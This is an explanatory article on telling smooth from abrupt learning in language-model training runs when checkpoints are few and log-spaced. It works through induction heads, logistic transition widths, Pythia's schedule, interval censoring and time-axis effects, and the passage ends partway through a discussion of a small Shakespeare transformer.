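# Telling smooth from abrupt learning when a training run has few, log-spaced checkpoints

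## What smooth, abrupt and discontinuous learning mean

Some of a neural network's abilities improve gradually over the whole training run. Others seem to appear within a short part of it, and researchers call that kind of learning abrupt, sudden or emergent, or a "phase transition", a term borrowed from physics. To tell the two apart, they test copies of the network saved during training. With large models these copies are usually few and far apart, so a score that is low in one copy and high in the next may have risen steadily in between or jumped within a few updates. The difference matters in practice because some safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that an AI system is safe enough for a stated use) assume that dangerous abilities will not jump between one test and the next.

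### Steps, loss, checkpoints and seeds

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes the weights in steps. At each step, the training program computes the loss on a batch of text and moves the weights slightly in a direction that lowers it. The loss on a single token, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 nats if the model gave that token a 50% chance and 3.0 nats if it gave it a 5% chance.

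A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one training step, which researchers can test later. A metric is a rule that turns the model's outputs on a test into a number, such as loss or the percentage of exactly right answers. The same learning can look gradual or sudden depending on which of these two metrics researchers use.

A run also depends on chance. The starting weights are random, and the order of the training text usually is too. A number called the seed fixes these choices. Runs that differ only in seed are repeats of one experiment, and very small initial differences between runs can grow during training. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, cites a finding that changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can have the same effect as redrawing all of them.

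Hardly anyone saves a checkpoint at every step. A model with 13 billion weights takes up 26 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so saving it at each of 143,000 steps would fill about 3.7 petabytes, and every copy would then need testing. It is common to save often at the start and rarely later. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) supports saving fewer later checkpoints because the model's features (the patterns that its internal activity encodes) change more slowly by then. Log-spaced checkpoints follow this approach by increasing the step number by a roughly constant factor. With a factor of 2, the steps are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and eighteen checkpoints reach from step 1 to step 131,072.

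Pythia, a family of public models used in much of this research, mixes two spacing schemes. Each model has 154 checkpoints, at step 0, at the powers of two up to 512, and then at every thousandth step up to 143,000 (*Learning to Read Out*, 2026). Many analyses use far fewer. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) uses 19, spaced roughly evenly in the logarithm of the step. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) uses 29 and compares two seeds at each. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) mostly uses six, at steps 0, 16, 128, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, so after step 16 each step number is about eight to ten times the previous one. An interval is the stretch of training between two neighbouring checkpoints, which record the model's state only at the interval's start and end.

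### Induction heads and emergent abilities

The best-known example of abrupt learning in language models is the formation of induction heads. An attention head is a component of a transformer, the standard architecture for these models, that moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head is one that continues a pattern seen earlier in the text. If a story has mentioned "Captain Okafor" and the word "Captain" appears again, the head attends to the token that followed "Captain" the first time and raises the probability of "Okafor". This takes a pair of heads in different layers. The earlier head records at each position which token came just before, and the later head attends to a position where the recorded token matches the current one. Induction heads never form in an ordinary single-layer model because it has no earlier layer to record the preceding tokens.

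Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They mainly measured in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text to predict later text, by how much lower the model's loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference stayed below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, reached roughly 0.4 nats by about 5 billion, and then hardly changed. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a small bump there. Olsson and colleagues called the event a phase change, with melting ice as a possible analogy, and elsewhere in the paper called it "discontinuous".

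Olsson and colleagues had good evidence that induction heads account for much of in-context learning in small models, since it fell sharply when they removed the heads. The evidence for how quickly the heads formed depends on the checkpoints. For the small models they had 200 checkpoints, one every 50 steps, or about every 50 million tokens. They place the phase change in these models at roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens, a range that includes about forty checkpoints. For the larger models, which went up to 13 billion weights, they had 14 or 15 checkpoints at doubling step numbers. In the models whose batch size stayed constant, only one checkpoint falls between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, at about 4.3 billion. They warn that with 15 points in time, it is less surprising that two changes seem to coincide.

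Later work has mostly examined when induction heads form, which does not establish how quickly they form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that batch size and context size (the length of text that the model sees at once) predict well when the heads form, while model size adds nothing significant. By their formula, doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps before the heads form by about 23%, and doubling the context size reduces it by about 35%. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found instead that the time to emergence grows with the square of the context length. The two results may not conflict, because Muşat and colleagues used a minimal artificial task and a modified transformer, while Aoyama and colleagues used natural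 text.

Related research uses much the same vocabulary to compare models. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, and then well above chance at 13 billion parameters. Each point on such a plot is a separate, finished model, so the plot shows how ability changes with scale, not during a training run. The definition also doesn't require the change to be abrupt. An ability that improved gradually over a thousandfold increase in scale would qualify, provided the smallest models lacked it. However, Wei and colleagues also describe a critical threshold and a "phase transition", and later work has kept this description. For example, the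 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes these abilities as appearing abruptly once scale reaches a certain level.

### Why a literal discontinuity is the wrong question

A curve is discontinuous at a point if it still jumps there however closely one zooms in. A training run can't be examined more finely than one step. The weights change slightly between step 700 and step 701, and each step has one score. Both continuous and discontinuous curves can pass through any such list of scores, so the question of whether learning was literally discontinuous has no answer. If we idealise training by letting the size of each step shrink to zero, the weights follow a continuous path in every run, and any score that depends continuously on them also changes continuously. A score that counts right answers jumps by one question at a time, whether learning is slow or fast.

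Physics has the same difficulty with real phase transitions. Hohm (2026), in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, defines them as discontinuities in thermodynamic quantities at particular temperatures, and shows that they occur only in the limit of infinitely many particles. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009) makes the same point. A bucket of water holds a finite number of molecules, about 10²⁵, so strictly speaking it freezes smoothly, but the change is so sharp that the infinite limit describes it for practical purposes.

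Machine learning researchers adopted the term but mostly dropped the limit. Zhao (2026) restores it in *From Approximation to Emergence*, where a claim of emergence has to name a sequence of models, a distribution of test questions and a metric, and each finite curve is smooth while the limiting curve changes sharply. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use "phase transition" for any qualitative shift, without assuming a discontinuity. Aoyama and colleagues treat "emergence", "phase change" and "phase transition" as synonyms. The looser usage is harmless unless someone infers a discontinuity from it. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) comes close to doing so when it reports "cusp-like discontinuities" directly along the epoch axis, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. Measurements at separate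 points on that axis can show a quick change from one to the next, but not a discontinuity.

Whether learning counts as abrupt therefore depends on the time scale. In the larger models of Olsson and colleagues, the induction-head window runs from about 1% to about 2% of the way through training, which looks abrupt on a plot of the whole run. In their small models, trained on about 10 billion tokens, the range of 1 to 3 billion tokens is a fifth of the run.

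Calling learning abrupt also requires specifying which quantity is being measured. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports a sudden drop in the loss of a small transformer as its induction heads form. Barez and colleagues note that in controlled settings of this kind, many heads develop induction-like behaviour gradually, and their combined effect produces the sharp change. Someone tracking a single head and someone tracking the loss could therefore correctly reach different conclusions about whether the learning was abrupt.

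People who report a jump may mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is different:

- The change was fast. A large part of the rise took place within a small part of training. Two checkpoints close together can establish this.
- The change was faster than the checkpoints can show. The whole rise fell inside one interval, which puts a ceiling on how long it took and no floor. This is largely a fact about the schedule, since denser checkpoints might have caught the score halfway up.
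- The change was a discontinuity. No set of checkpoints can establish this, not even one per step.

For the larger models of Olsson and colleagues, the checkpoints support calling the change "fast" on a scale of doublings, but they don't show how much faster than a doubling it was. The small models' checkpoints also support "fast", and they are close enough together to trace the rise. It is a little odd, then, that the word "discontinuous" appears in the discussion of the small models.

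### The logistic curve, its width and the size of a jump

Comparing such claims requires a curve whose speed is a single number. The logistic curve is the usual choice:

f(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u − u0)/s))

Here u is the natural logarithm of the training step and f is the share of its total rise that the score has completed, from 0 to 1. The constant u0 is the position of the midpoint, where f = 0.5, and s sets how stretched the curve is. The transition width W is the stretch of training in which the score goes from 10% to 90% of its rise. Setting f to 0.1 gives u = u0 − s ln 9, and setting it to 0.9 gives u = u0 + s ln 9, so

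W = 2 ln 9 × s ≈ 4.39s

Because u is a logarithm, the step number at 90% is exp(W) times the step number at 10%. Dividing W by ln 2 ≈ 0.69 gives the number of times the step count doubles between those points.

| Transition width, in doublings | Factor of training from 10% to 90% | s | Largest rise within any one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.07 | 0.016 | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.079 | 98% |
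| 1 | 2 | 0.158 | 80% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.315 | 50% |
| 6 | 64 | 0.946 | 18% |

Real learning curves need not be logistic. Many start slowly and finish fast, or the reverse, and some never level off, so their "total rise" is a guess. The logistic curve still helps separate when a change came (u0) from how fast it was (s), which can vary separately in experiments. When Aoyama and colleagues changed the batch size, the starting point of the rise in their induction-head score moved, but its slope showed no significant trend. When they changed how much of the training text contained repeated word pairs, the slope changed, but the starting point did not move significantly.

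A jump is a rise larger than a stated size within a stated factor of training. Anyone who claims a jump has to give both numbers, because changing either can change whether a curve has one. For example, a curve with a width of one doubling gains as much as 80% of its total rise within a factor of 2, but at most 15% within a factor of 1.1. It therefore has a jump if we define one as half of the total rise within a factor of 2, but not if we shorten the span to a factor of 1.1. In these terms, Olsson and colleagues reported a jump of about 0.25 nats or more within a factor of 2. A discontinuity is the limiting case, with a width of zero.

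Two checkpoints can be too few to distinguish a gradual rise from a sudden one. Suppose a score has completed 2% of its rise at step 512 and 98% at step 1,024. A logistic curve that climbs from 10% to 90% in about 285 steps (0.56 doublings), from step 595 to step 880, would pass through both points. So would a curve that stays at 2% until step 700 and reaches 98% at step 701. The checkpoints show that 96% of the rise happened within a factor of 2 in steps, but not whether it came from a few hundred modest improvements or a single large one.

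Judging a report of sudden or smooth learning starts with the checkpoint schedule, because the intervals between checkpoints limit what anyone could have seen. The time axis is next, since the same points look steeper or flatter on a logarithmic scale than on a linear one, followed by the metric, which can itself sharpen or flatten a rise. It is then worth asking what a statistical test or fitted curve adds, and whether runs with other seeds show the same thing. The wording of the claim comes last, and it should specify how large the rise is, within what factor of training it happens, and in which quantity.

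## What a checkpoint schedule can resolve

Most studies of how language models learn use checkpoints that someone else chose to save. Researchers can only select from those checkpoints, and they usually skip some, which widens the gaps between the ones they study.

### The public schedules

Pythia's 154 checkpoints are the fewest steps apart at the start of training, but the ratio between consecutive step numbers is also largest there. The step number roughly doubles from each checkpoint to the next until step 2,000. It grows by a factor of 1.2 from step 5,000 to the next checkpoint, and by only 1.007 at the end of training.

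The Stanford GPT-2 models, another public family, have many more early checkpoints than Pythia. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* lists 609 checkpoints for each model: every 10 steps up to step 100, every 50 up to 2,000, every 100 up to 20,000 and every 1,000 up to 400,000. This schedule has ten intervals between steps 500 and 1,000, where Pythia's has essentially one.

Most other public model families have sparser checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out*, which follows how a model's output weights develop, found few families with the several checkpoints around step 1,000 that its analysis required. The table combines that paper's survey with the Pythia and Stanford schedules.

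| Model family | Public checkpoints from the main training stage | Number in steps 1 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford GPT-2 | 609, from every 10 steps to every 1,000 | 28 |
| Pythia | 154, at powers of two and then every 1,000 steps | 11 |
| OLMo-2-7B | from step 150 or earlier to step 928,000 | at least 6 |
| Olmo 3 | none between step 0 and step 1,000 | at most 1 |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | a few previews, from step 2,500 | 0 |
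| TinyLlama | from step 5,000 (10 billion tokens) | 0 |
| SmolLM3 | every 40,000 steps (about 94 billion tokens) | 0 |

The schedules in the lower rows can't answer some kinds of question. In the models Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads had formed by about 5 billion tokens. If TinyLlama and SmolLM3 behaved at all similarly, their first public checkpoints after step 0 already contain induction heads, so these checkpoints can't show how fast the heads formed.

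Researchers can also overlook missing early checkpoints when they compare model families. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, tracked the probability that models give to correct word forms, such as "books" rather than "book" after "I love". In Pythia they found a flat phase that ends before 100 million tokens (about step 48), a rise that lasts until somewhere between 1 and 10 billion tokens, and a plateau. They write that Olmo 3 appears to go through the same three phases, but regret that it has no public checkpoints near the first turning point. The Olmo 3 evidence therefore covers only the later part of the rise and the plateau, and the existence of an earlier flat phase and how sharply it ended are extrapolated from Pythia.

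### How studies thin the schedules further

Of the 19 Pythia checkpoints in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, the first six are at steps 0, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,000, and the last three are at 64,000, 96,000 and 143,000. The last interval covers 33% of the training run, and the last two cover 55%. A change that took 40,000 steps could fit inside the last interval and look like a single jump between two checkpoints.

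The gap between steps 96,000 and 143,000 is easy to fill, since Pythia has 46 more public checkpoints in that range. No one saved any checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so that gap can't be filled from the public ones. When a paper reports a sudden change between two checkpoints, it helps to check whether the public schedule includes others between them that the paper didn't use.

Some studies leave out the early checkpoints. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) omits Pythia's power-of-two checkpoints to get evenly spaced measurements, which puts the first thousand steps into one interval. Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, took 123 measurements, one every 1,000 steps from 7,000 to 129,000. These choices are sensible for studying memorisation of training text and how well recent weight changes predict the next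 ones, but neither set of checkpoints could show an abrupt change in the first thousand steps.

Uneven spacing also distorts plots of the change from each checkpoint to the next, because a longer interval contains more training and so usually more change. *Learning to Read Out* includes four small models, with 31 million weights each, whose checkpoints mostly fall at powers of two. An extra checkpoint near step 2,479 was saved when an 11-hour job slot ended. One measure tracks how far certain directions in the output weights rotate between neighbouring checkpoints. In three of the four models, it peaks late, between the extra checkpoint and step 4,096. That interval is about 1,600 steps long, while the one before it is under 450. *Learning to Read Out* attributes the late peak to this difference in length and bases its conclusions about timing on another measure.

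### How much of a transition falls into one interval

For a logistic curve we can work out exactly how abrupt a given schedule will make it look. Let d be the length of an interval on the logarithmic axis, which is the natural logarithm of the later step number divided by the earlier one. For a doubling, d = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Suppose the midpoint of the transition, u0, lies halfway between the two checkpoints, so that they sit at u0 − d/2 and u0 + d/2. The share of the total rise that appears between them is

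f(u0 + d/2) − f(u0 − d/2) = 1/(1 + exp(−d/2s)) − 1/(1 + exp(d/2s)) = tanh(d/4s)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows from 0. This is the largest share that any interval of length d can show, because the logistic curve is steepest at its midpoint. Since the transition width is W = 2 ln 9 × s, the same result is tanh(ln 3 × d/W). Only the ratio of the interval to the transition width matters.

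The transition is hardest to spot when its midpoint falls exactly on a checkpoint. The rise then splits evenly between the intervals on either side, with ½ tanh(d/2s) in each.

The table below is for a doubling schedule. The values in the last column hold if the midpoint is equally likely to fall anywhere on the logarithmic axis.

| Transition width, in doublings | Largest rise if the midpoint is halfway between checkpoints | Largest rise if the midpoint is on a checkpoint | Chance that a checkpoint catches the score between 10% and 90% of its rise |
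|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 49% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 100% |
| 6 | 18% | 18% | 100% |

The same transition, one doubling wide, can therefore show a largest rise of 80% or 49%, depending on where the checkpoints fall. If a paper counts only rises above, say, 60% as abrupt, some of its classifications will depend on checkpoint placement. Adding the rises in two neighbouring intervals removes most of the problem, but it raises the upper bound on how long the change took from a factor of 2 to a factor of 4.

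If a transition is narrower than about half a doubling, its width hardly affects the scores at the checkpoints. When a transition half a doubling wide has its midpoint halfway between two checkpoints, 1.2% of the rise happens before the first checkpoint and 1.2% after the second, whereas a step would rise entirely between them. On a 200-question test where the score goes from none right to all right, that is a difference of two or three questions at each checkpoint, which ordinary noise in the score would hide.

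The formula can also be inverted to find a transition's maximum width. If an interval of length d contains a share R of the total rise, a logistic transition can be at most d × ln 3/artanh(R) wide, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. At a share of 80%, the maximum width equals the length of the interval, and at 98% it is a little under half that length. This limit assumes that the curve is roughly logistic and that the total rise is known, which is hard to establish if the score was still climbing when training stopped.

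Pythia's mixed schedule can make early skills look suddenly learned and later ones gradually learned, even when every transition is one doubling wide. If the midpoint of such a transition is halfway between the checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000, 79% of the rise falls in that interval. The share drops to 28% for a transition centered between 5,000 and 6,000, and to only 3% for one centered between 50,000 and 51,000. With the 19-checkpoint subset, late transitions look abrupt again, because 56% of the rise would fall between steps 96,000 and 143,000.

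Better spacing need not require more storage. For a transition one doubling wide, less than a quarter of the rise will fall between any two neighbouring checkpoints if each checkpoint is at most about 17% further into training than the one before. At that spacing, fewer than 80 checkpoints would cover Pythia's 143,000 steps, apart from the first few steps, where even consecutive steps are more than 17% apart. Pythia has 154 checkpoints but meets this standard only from step 6,000 onwards.

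### Copying in Pythia

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested five Pythia models, with 70, 160 or 410 million weights, on random sequences of tokens that repeat. A model can predict the repeat only by copying the earlier tokens, so the drop in loss on the repeat measures copying, the skill that induction heads provide. After 1.07 billion tokens of training, the drop was only 0.022 nats. At the next checkpoint it was 9.7 nats. Guessing evenly among Pythia's roughly 50,000 possible tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so 9.7 is close to the amount by which perfect copying would reduce the loss.

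Comparing token counts with the checkpoint schedule requires converting them to steps. According to the *pythia 70m* model card from EleutherAI, the research group that trained Pythia, every step used 2,097,152 tokens, so step 512 comes at 1.07 billion tokens and step 1,000 at 2.10 billion. No public checkpoint falls between these two, so a finer selection would not have helped. Copying went from absent to nearly complete within those 488 steps, over which the step count grew by a factor of 1.95. The change could have taken most of those steps or only a few.

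At step 512, Howe's score for previous-token heads, the earlier heads that induction heads rely on, had already reached 0.37, about ten times its starting level. The score for induction heads rose from 0.019 at step 512 to 0.93 at step 1,000. Copying rose in the same interval, so the checkpoints can't show which rose first.

All five models acquired copying at the same point, about 2.1 billion tokens. Howe reads this as consistent with the view of Aoyama and colleagues that the training configuration fixes the timing, because the five models share a batch size and context size. That may well be right, but part of the agreement comes from the checkpoint schedule, since any model that learned to copy between steps 513 and 1,000 would get the same date. In Howe's own repeated runs, where only the seed differed, the slowest run took 1.31 times as long as the fastest. If the Pythia models varied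 that much and their timing were unrelated to the checkpoint positions, all five would still fall within a single doubling interval about 60% of the time.

The agreement is still evidence against some alternatives, such as the time to learn copying growing in proportion to model size. The largest of the five models has nearly six times as many weights as the smallest, so proportional growth would have spread the dates over at least two checkpoint intervals and probably three. The data therefore support the claim that the five models learned to copy at times within a factor of 1.95 of one another, which is weaker than saying they learned at the same time.

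Howe lists checkpoint spacing among the study's limitations, and also argues that public models can't be used to forecast individual runs because there is only one run per configuration. That second limitation doesn't fully apply to small Pythia models, because EleutherAI has published repeats with other seeds. But the card for EleutherAI's *pythia 160m seed1* lists the same 154 checkpoints, with none between steps 512 and 1,000, so extra seeds would most likely give the same date again.

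The intervals differ widely in the two other model families that Howe tested, OLMo and OLMo-2. In OLMo, copying passed Howe's threshold of 2 nats between 8 and 12 billion tokens, a factor of 1.5. In OLMo-2, it did so between 1 and 21 billion tokens, a factor of 21 or about 4.4 doublings. Even a slow transition, four doublings wide, could show 84% of its rise in an interval that long. The OLMo-2 checkpoints are still good evidence that the previous-token heads come first, because these heads had begun to form at 1 billion tokens, when copying was still absent. A sparse schedule can show the order of two events if a checkpoint falls between them.

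### Interval censoring

Medical researchers have the same problem. In a trial of radiotherapy for melanoma that had spread to the brain, doctors scanned patients every three months. If one scan was clear and the next showed a new tumour, the doctors knew only that it had appeared between the two. *Semiparametric accelerated failure time models with time-varying covariates under partly interval censoring* (Bhaskaran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) treats such times as interval-censored. A tumour already visible on the first scan is left-censored, and one that has not appeared by the end of the trial is right-censored. In training runs, induction heads already present in TinyLlama's first checkpoint after step 0 are left-censored, and an ability that a model still lacks at its last step is right-censored.

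A statistical model can account for the gaps between checkpoints without guessing when in a gap an event happened. Let F(t) be the probability that the event has happened by step t. An event between checkpoints L and R contributes F(R) − F(L) to the likelihood, which measures how well the model fits the data. An event that happened by the first checkpoint, R, is left-censored and contributes F(R). One that had not happened by the last checkpoint, L, is right-censored and contributes 1 − F(L).

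People often guess anyway, by treating the midpoint as the observed date. Bhaskaran and colleagues warn that this can severely bias estimates of what affects the timing. *HIV incidence declines in a rural South African population* describes a similar bias in yearly infection rates, where people may go a year or more between tests. *Estimation of colorectal adenoma recurrence with dependent censoring* adds that the standard errors can be too small, because the calculation treats the dates as exactly known. It also notes that midpoints don't bias the share of patients whose disease has returned by the end of the trial, if the timing of the examinations is unrelated to the disease. The counterpart in a training run is whether an ability is present at the last checkpoint, which doesn't depend on how we date its arrival.

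Using midpoints would date copying to step 756 in all five Pythia models, so the spread between models and any standard error calculated from these dates would be zero. The interval-censored likelihood is equally high for every distribution that lies wholly between steps 512 and 1,000, whether the five models learned to copy at the same step or hundreds of steps apart. It therefore correctly gives no estimate of the spread within the interval.

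Midpoints can also make a trivial difference look large. Suppose one Pythia run acquires an ability at step 990 and another at step 1,010. The first falls in the interval from 512 to 1,000 and the second in the interval from 1,000 to 2,000, so their midpoints are 756 and 1,500. The midpoints differ by about a factor of two, although the actual steps differ by only 2%. The midpoint also depends on the axis. Halfway between 1 and 21 billion tokens is 11 billion on a linear axis and 4.6 billion on a logarithmic one.

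The same caution applies to findings that timing did not change. In the small models of *Learning to Read Out*, raising the learning rate of the output weights sixteenfold moved the step at which features typically peaked from 128 to 32. Halving the warmup, the opening phase in which the learning rate climbs to its maximum, left the peak at step 64. The nearest checkpoints on either side were at steps 32 and 128, so a shift of 20% or 30% could have gone unseen. *Learning to Read Out* appropriately limits its claim, saying that the timing stayed the same "on our checkpoint grid".

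### A rise and fall inside one interval

Checkpoints can be used to date an event only if they show that it happened. If a score rises after one checkpoint and falls back before the next, both checkpoints will have low scores and a plot of them will not show the rise. Two neighbouring checkpoints give only the net change between them, so the sum of the absolute changes between neighbouring checkpoints is a lower limit on how much the score moved in total. Testing more checkpoints can raise that limit but never reduce it.

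Models can lose abilities during training. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, Howe's induction score fell from 0.93 soon after the heads formed to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens, or about step 32,000. That loss is visible because it lasted across checkpoints. An ability that appeared at step 1,100 and was gone by step 1,900 would not show up in any Pythia checkpoint.

*Learning to Read Out* shows how much the choice of checkpoints can matter for detecting short-lived changes. It breaks a model's output weights into thousands of features and sorts them by how their strength changes during training. With 32 checkpoints of the one-billion-weight Pythia model, starting from step 0, it classes 24% of features as peaking early and then decaying. When the same analysis starts from step 256, omitting only the first 0.2% of training, the share is 0.02%.

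### Thinned records of infant development

The most direct way to see how sampling changes the apparent shape of learning is to delete observations from a dense record and compare the result with the original. Adolph, Robinson and colleagues (2008), in *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?*, did this with infants learning to sit, crawl, stand and walk. Parents in eleven families marked 32 motor skills as present or absent on a daily checklist. This gave 261 usable records, each following one skill in one child. Adolph and colleagues then sampled the records at every interval from 2 to 31 days, tried every possible starting day, and filled each gap with the last observed value.

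Only 15.7% of the daily records showed abrupt learning, meaning a single switch, usually from absent to present. The others went back and forth, 13 times on average and in one case 72 times. One child stood unaided one day and every day after, while another switched between standing and not standing 21 times over several weeks. With an observation every two weeks, the two children were indistinguishable. With one observation a month, 92.7% of all records looked like a single step.

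| Record | Average number of switches | Share of the back-and-forth records that look like a single step |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 11.7 | 0% |
| Weekly | 2.5 | 51% |
| Monthly | 1.2 | 91% |

The loss was greater going from daily to weekly observations than from weekly to monthly. With observations 30 days apart, the estimated age at which a skill became stable was off by 15 days on average, and 59% of the estimates were too late. Some of this lateness comes from the filling rule, which counts a skill as absent until an observation shows it. Papers on language models have the same bias when they date an ability's emergence to the first checkpoint where it was present.

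Sparse observations can make learning look smoother as well as more abrupt. Adolph and colleagues contrast their yes-or-no records with measurements of children's height. Daily measurements show infants growing in spurts of up to 1.65 cm in a day, separated by days or weeks of no growth. Measurements taken every few months give the smooth curves on a paediatrician's chart. Both kinds of record lose the detail between observations, but a yes-or-no record shows a step, while people join height measurements with a smooth line. A loss curve drawn through a few checkpoints could hide a jump in the same way.

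The comparison with neural networks has limits. An infant has good and bad days, which probably explains much of the back-and-forth, but a checkpoint's weights are fixed, and researchers can retest it as often as they like. The percentages are also specific to motor skills at these ages, so there is no reason to expect the same numbers when comparing monthly records of infants with checkpoints saved on a doubling schedule. The method still applies to training runs, because anyone with a dense set of checkpoints, such as Stanford's 609, can delete most of them and check whether a conclusion still holds.

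Learning has no equivalent of the rule in audio recording that the sampling rate must be more than twice the highest frequency in the signal. Adolph and colleagues give two reasons: most learning curves are not made of repeating waves, and the time scale of the change is usually what the study is trying to find out. They recommend a coarse pass to find roughly when a skill develops, then observations as close together as possible, starting before the apparent onset because coarse estimates tend to be late. For copying in Pythia, the coarse pass already exists, and a dense pass would require resuming training from step 512 and saving checkpoints more often.

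## How the time axis changes the apparent speed of learning

Papers plot scores against the step number, the checkpoint's position in the list, or the logarithm of the step, and the same rise can look steep on one of these axes and gradual on another. Pythia's first 1,000 steps take up 0.7% of the axis when it shows the step number, 7% when it shows the checkpoint's position, and 58% when it shows the logarithm of the step.

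If a score f has slope df/dt against the step number t, its slope against ln t is t × df/dt. On a log axis, a gain of one point per thousand steps therefore looks a hundred times steeper at step 100,000 than at step 1,000.

### Two slow curves that look fast

Suppose a model closes the same fraction of its remaining gap at every step. The share of the total rise that it has completed is then

f(t) = 1 − exp(−t/T)

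where T is the step at which it is 63% of the way. Against the step number, this curve is steepest at the very start and flattens from then on, so nobody would call it abrupt. On a log axis it becomes an S-curve, with a flat stretch, a rise and a plateau. The score reaches 10% at 0.105T and 90% at 2.303T, so the rise always spans a factor of 22 (1.34 powers of ten, or about 4.5 doublings), whatever T is.

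A model that gains the same amount at every step makes half its gain in the last doubling of the run. If its eighteen checkpoints fall at doubling steps from 1 to 131,072, it has made 0.2% of its gain by the ninth checkpoint, 12.5% by the fifteenth, and 25%, 50% and 100% by the last three. On a logarithmic time axis, this steady learning looks like a late take-off.

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023), the paper that introduced those models, reports a late "phase change" of this sort. After step 65,000, the accuracy of the larger models began to correlate with how often the relevant terms occurred in the training text. A linear rise from step 0 would have been 45% complete by then, so if the correlation was absent until that point, it started late. But it need not have grown quickly, because the remaining 78,000 steps are little more than one doubling of the step count, and even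 steady growth across all of them would look abrupt on a log axis.

Both curves are useful as benchmarks. Between steps t and rt, constant-rate learning completes a fraction exp(−t/T) − exp(−rt/T) of its rise. This fraction is largest at t = T ln r/(r − 1), where it equals r^(−1/(r−1)) × (1 − 1/r). For a straight line, the largest fraction is 1 − 1/r.

| Factor of training, r | Most that constant-rate learning can gain | Most that a straight-line rise can gain |
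|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 47% | 75% |
| 10 | 70% | 90% |
| 31 | 86% | 97% |
| 100 | 95% | 99% |

In the induction-head results of Olsson and colleagues, at least about 60% of the rise in in-context learning came within a factor of 2 in training time, which exceeds both benchmarks.

### Grammar in Pythia-1B

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied how a model's internal features change during training, and looked for phase transitions to decide which checkpoints to compare. They tested subject–verb agreement, such as whether a model gives "have" a higher probability than "has" after "The octopi". In Pythia-1B they describe a phase transition from 128 million to 4 billion tokens (steps 64 to 2,000), during which accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) to above 90%.

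That range is a factor of 31. Constant-rate learning goes from 10% to 90% of its rise over a factor of 22, so the range alone does not show that learning was faster than constant-rate.

Suppose accuracy eventually levels off at 95%. A constant-rate curve that reaches 90% at step 2,000 would then be at 53% at step 64, 61% at step 256, 69% at step 512 and 80% at step 1,000. The reported starting point of about 50% is three points below the curve's 53%, which hints at a slower start and a faster rise, but the reported figure is rounded. With 3,577 test items the standard error is about 0.8 points, so the unrounded score would probably be precise enough to distinguish a slower start from a constant rate.

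A better check is the largest gain within any doubling of training time. If learning happened at a constant rate, a doubling could add at most a quarter of the total gain, or about 11 points, so a gain of 20 points between two neighbouring checkpoints would be evidence against a constant rate. Anyone can run this check on Pythia's public checkpoints.

The analysis would be worth running separately for each kind of sentence. Bayazit and colleagues see a smaller bend at 1 billion tokens, which they take as a hint that the model learns irregular plurals before harder sentences with a distracting noun. If so, the average could be a broad curve made of several narrower ones.

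The same caution applies to their multilingual model, BLOOM-1B, where accuracy "jumps" at 6 billion tokens. The previous checkpoint they selected is at 550 million tokens, about 11 times earlier, and learning at a constant rate can produce 71% of the total rise in accuracy over an interval that long. They acknowledge that the choice of checkpoints can influence their conclusions. Their main findings, about which features appear and disappear, don't depend on the transition being fast.

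### A claimed transition on a linear axis

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* addresses the axis problem by looking for a transition on a linear epoch axis. The researchers trained a transformer with 3.6 million weights on about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare, for 600 epochs and with five seeds. At each checkpoint they generated 30,000 characters, split them into words, and counted a word as correct if it occurs in the training text.

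They then tracked several measures, averaged over the seeds:

- the average length of correct words
- the number of different correct and incorrect words
- the index of dispersion, which is the variance of the word count in windows of 21 words divided by its mean (1 if words fall at random, lower if they are evenly spread)
- the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the whole distribution of those counts is from a random one

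The last two show cusps at epochs 230 to 250, according to the paper. Around the same time, the average length of correct words grows from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters along an S-curve, while the training and validation losses stay smooth.

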